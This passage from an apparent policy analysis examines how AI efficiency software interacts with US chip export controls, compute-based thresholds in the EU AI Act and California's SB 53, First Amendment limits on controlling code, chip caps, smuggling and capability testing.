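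A second part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

Chips that never leave the US need no export licence. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

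### What 12 million TPP can train

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit is equivalent to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s.

The number is the same for the H800 and H200, and about 333 for the B200. DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2,788,000 hours of H800 time. On 758 chips with the same efficiency, it would take

2,788,000 ÷ 758 ≈ 3,678 hours, or about 153 days.

A lab could therefore repeat that run in five months without its data centre passing the limit. The assumption about efficiency is reasonable, because a smaller cluster is usually easier to keep busy. The cluster would also have enough memory, since 758 H100s have 61 terabytes and V3's weights, gradients and optimiser state take up about 9 terabytes. The lab would need more time or more chips for its experiments.

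But V3 is two years old, and the limit is much tighter for newer models. By the usual formula, V4-Pro and LongCat-2.0 would each take about 15 months to train on 758 chips running at the speed of DeepSeek's H800s.

Efficiency software shortens these times but doesn't change the limit. Using the central estimates from earlier, the V3 run would have taken about 213 days with older open software. With DeepSeek's methods it takes 153, and adding the Muon optimiser would cut it to about 124. The same 12 million TPP therefore allows about 1.7 times as much training as it would with the older software.

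Other algorithmic progress adds to this. The table shows how long 758 H100s would take to train a model as good as V3 if the computation required falls threefold or sixfold a year. The last two columns show how far BIS would have to lower the limit to keep the training time at 153 days.

| Years after the rule | Days needed, threefold progress | Days needed, sixfold progress | Limit needed, sixfold progress (TPP) | Limit in H100s |
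|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 153 | 153 | 12 million | 758 |
| 1 | 51 | 26 | 2 million | 126 |
| 2 | 17 | 4 | 333,000 | 21 |

Whether this matters depends on what the limit is for. It will soon not stop anyone from getting a V3-class model, but it can still keep Chinese labs from renting enough chips to match the leading American models, because those models are improving too.

A lab might also try to rent 758 chips in each of several data centres. The rule treats data centres as linked if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole, so sites sharing a single training run would probably count as linked. But methods such as Ant Group's EDiT let separate groups of chips communicate less often, which makes a shared run harder for an operator who sees only one site to detect.

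### Training-compute thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 use the number of operations in a training run to decide which models need oversight, but neither law prevents anyone from training a model. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. SB 53 requires large developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents.

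Most of the software covered so far does not help a developer stay below these thresholds, because it speeds up operations without reducing their number. Muon and better model designs do reduce the number of operations. If training a model would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations with AdamW and Muon saves 20 per cent, the total falls to 0.96 × 10²⁵, just under the EU threshold.

The best Chinese open models are already close to the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The usual formula gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ for V4-Pro, 3 per cent below the threshold, but it leaves out attention and post-training, so the true figure is probably above 10²⁵. All of these models are far below California's threshold.

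If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer can match a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train using only 10²⁵ after about 15 months, or after about 25 months if it improves threefold. Anthropic's disclosure of December 4, 2026 suggests that the 10²⁶ threshold is already out of date, since most of the Claude models the company released this year took fewer operations than that.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute can miss capable models, and that relying on it alone had left an incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face outside regulation. Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and has recommended 10²⁵ since June. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes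 it trains more efficiently. He also wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

The disclosure also bears on proposals for international agreements to slow AI development. backslashN discusses one called Plan A, which would make algorithmic advances public on the reasoning that inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. If leading models need less computation than the plan's supporters assumed, smaller, unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that this depends on how much computation the dangerous capabilities need. He guessed that Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods are three times as efficient, so matching it would still take 10²⁶. On these guesses, an agreement could still work after one round of efficiency gains but fail after another.

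### Whether the US could control the code

US export rules do not apply to most published software, though some encryption code requires a notice to the government. Software counts as published once its owner makes it publicly available, such as by posting it on an open website, without restricting further distribution. DeepGEMM, Megatron-LM and PyTorch all meet this definition.

BIS wrote that exclusion into its own regulations and could try to narrow it. Doing so would mainly restrict Americans and would have little effect on code that DeepSeek writes and publishes in China, since a US licence rule cannot stop a Chinese company from sharing its own work at home.

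Those Americans could challenge the rule under the First Amendment, as programmers did in the 1990s when the government required licences to publish encryption code online. The courts have given code real but limited protection:

- In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that the licence requirement was an unconstitutional restraint on speech before publication. The court withdrew the opinion to hear the case again, and the government relaxed its rules before it could do so.
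- In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that source code is protected speech. It added that the government may regulate what code does if this serves a substantial interest and restricts no more speech than necessary.
- In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court accepted that code is speech but upheld an order that stopped a website from posting a program to decrypt DVDs.

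A kernel is easier to regulate than an essay because it does something when it runs. But efficient matrix multiplication code is useful to almost everyone who trains a model, and the government would have to show that suppressing it protects national security even though foreign labs publish similar code. I think a general licence requirement for efficiency code would probably fail in court, though none of these cases settles the question.

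The US tried to control model weights through the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted models whose weights anyone could download. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* points out that the control also covered foreign models trained on US-controlled chips, which gave their developers a reason to publish the weights.

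The control was also meant to limit the renting of computing power. According to National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster*, the rule did this indirectly, by presuming that some cloud services for Chinese developers would lead to an illegal export of weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally removed the weight control and replaced the indirect limit on renting with a direct one.

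### Limits that fall over time and limits on quantity

Regulators could keep lowering their thresholds as software improves. To keep pace with sixfold progress, BIS would have to cut its limit for rented computing power to the equivalent of 21 H100s within two years, which is fewer than three ordinary eight-GPU servers contain. Long before the limit fell that far, firms doing routine work would need licences, and BIS would have to process far more applications. Lower thresholds for training runs would similarly cover universities and small companies. Compliance with these thresholds is also hard to check, because labs usually keep their training compute secret.

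A limit on the total number of chips applies regardless of the size of any one data centre or training run. The AI Diffusion Rule would have capped most countries at 790 million TPP each through 2027, which CSIS converts to 49,901 H100s. CSIS warns that the cap would allow only about 22,000 B200s or 13,000 GB300s, but these newer chips would supply the same amount of arithmetic. With a 1.7-fold gain from software, the cap would allow as much training as about 85,000 H100s could do without that gain.

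A relative cap avoids this problem. Exporters may not ship more than half as many H200s to China as to U.S. customers, and efficiency code that both countries use leaves that ratio unchanged. The cap covers only the H200, though, so it does not limit China's share of all computing power.

Country caps also strain US relations with the countries they limit. CSIS expected Malaysia to lose the most, because data centre capacity there was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027. It warned that countries in the middle tier might build systems that depended less on the US and turn to open models, many of them Chinese.

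Smuggling weakens any limit on quantity. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts is enough for roughly a million of them. Together, they could do more arithmetic than all the chips Huawei will produce in 2026. The total is uncertain, partly because some of the evidence comes from trade statistics that also include ordinary servers. If it is roughly right, better enforcement could matter more than any adjustment for software.

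### Controls on memory, chipmaking tools and cloud access

Open code weakens controls on HBM and chipmaking equipment less than it weakens other hardware limits, because it can make existing chips more productive but cannot increase their number. Even with a 1.7-fold gain, Huawei's 2026 chips would supply only about a fifteenth as much computing power as Nvidia's. DeepSeek's Ascend kernels offset part of the shortage by making each Huawei chip more useful.

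These controls take years to work because buyers stockpile before the rules start. They also need help from allied governments, since South Korean firms make most HBM, and Dutch and Japanese firms make important chipmaking tools. Those firms lose sales in China, which leaves Chinese companies such as CXMT a larger market at home.

Open code makes cloud controls easier to evade. It lets a lab do more with the 758 chips it may rent, and methods that need less communication make it easier to spread work over several sites. But the November rule still stops a lab from openly renting tens of thousands of chips in one place, and even a 3.4-fold software gain, the high estimate, could not make up for the difference.

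The rule against remote access quickly caused problems. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its AI server makers to stop sending servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, that Dell and Supermicro could not deliver servers already ordered, and that banks froze loans for related projects. Some operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. In *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, Stan (2026) reports that the seller GPU Mart attributed a surge in B300 sales to the rule, and that a Shenzhen vendor said he also sold to Russians and Iranians. The rule may therefore push some chips into China, where US officials have even less influence over their use.

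### Withholding code and testing models

American labs could agree not to publish efficiency code, which would avoid a First Amendment fight as long as the agreement was truly voluntary. They already keep much of their best work private. Withholding more would not take back what Chinese labs have already downloaded or stop DeepSeek and Moonshot from publishing. Open code also seems to narrow the gap by at most two and a half months.

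Withholding efficiency software would hurt universities, start-ups and American companies that rely on shared tools. American developers would also risk losing improvements from abroad, such as Moonshot's work on Muon. Secrecy may delay other labs for less time in future, because AI agents can now write and tune kernels, as the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute's AuraKernel does on Ascend chips. The case for withholding is strongest when a new method gives a large gain and other labs are unlikely to find it soon.

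Efficiency gains do not weaken capability tests, because a model that can break into a well-defended network fails a hacking test however few operations its training took. But a model can be tested only during or after training, and a developer cannot recall weights that it has already published. Tests can also miss abilities that a user later brings out with further training. US or European regulators can require tests before a model enters their markets, but they cannot make a Chinese lab test a model before releasing it at home.

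Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that labs adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. A more efficient lab would reach a limit with less computation but would still have to stop there. Kaplan welcomes shared measures of this kind, but pretraining loss doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning, so a lab could keep improving its models without crossing a limit based on loss alone.
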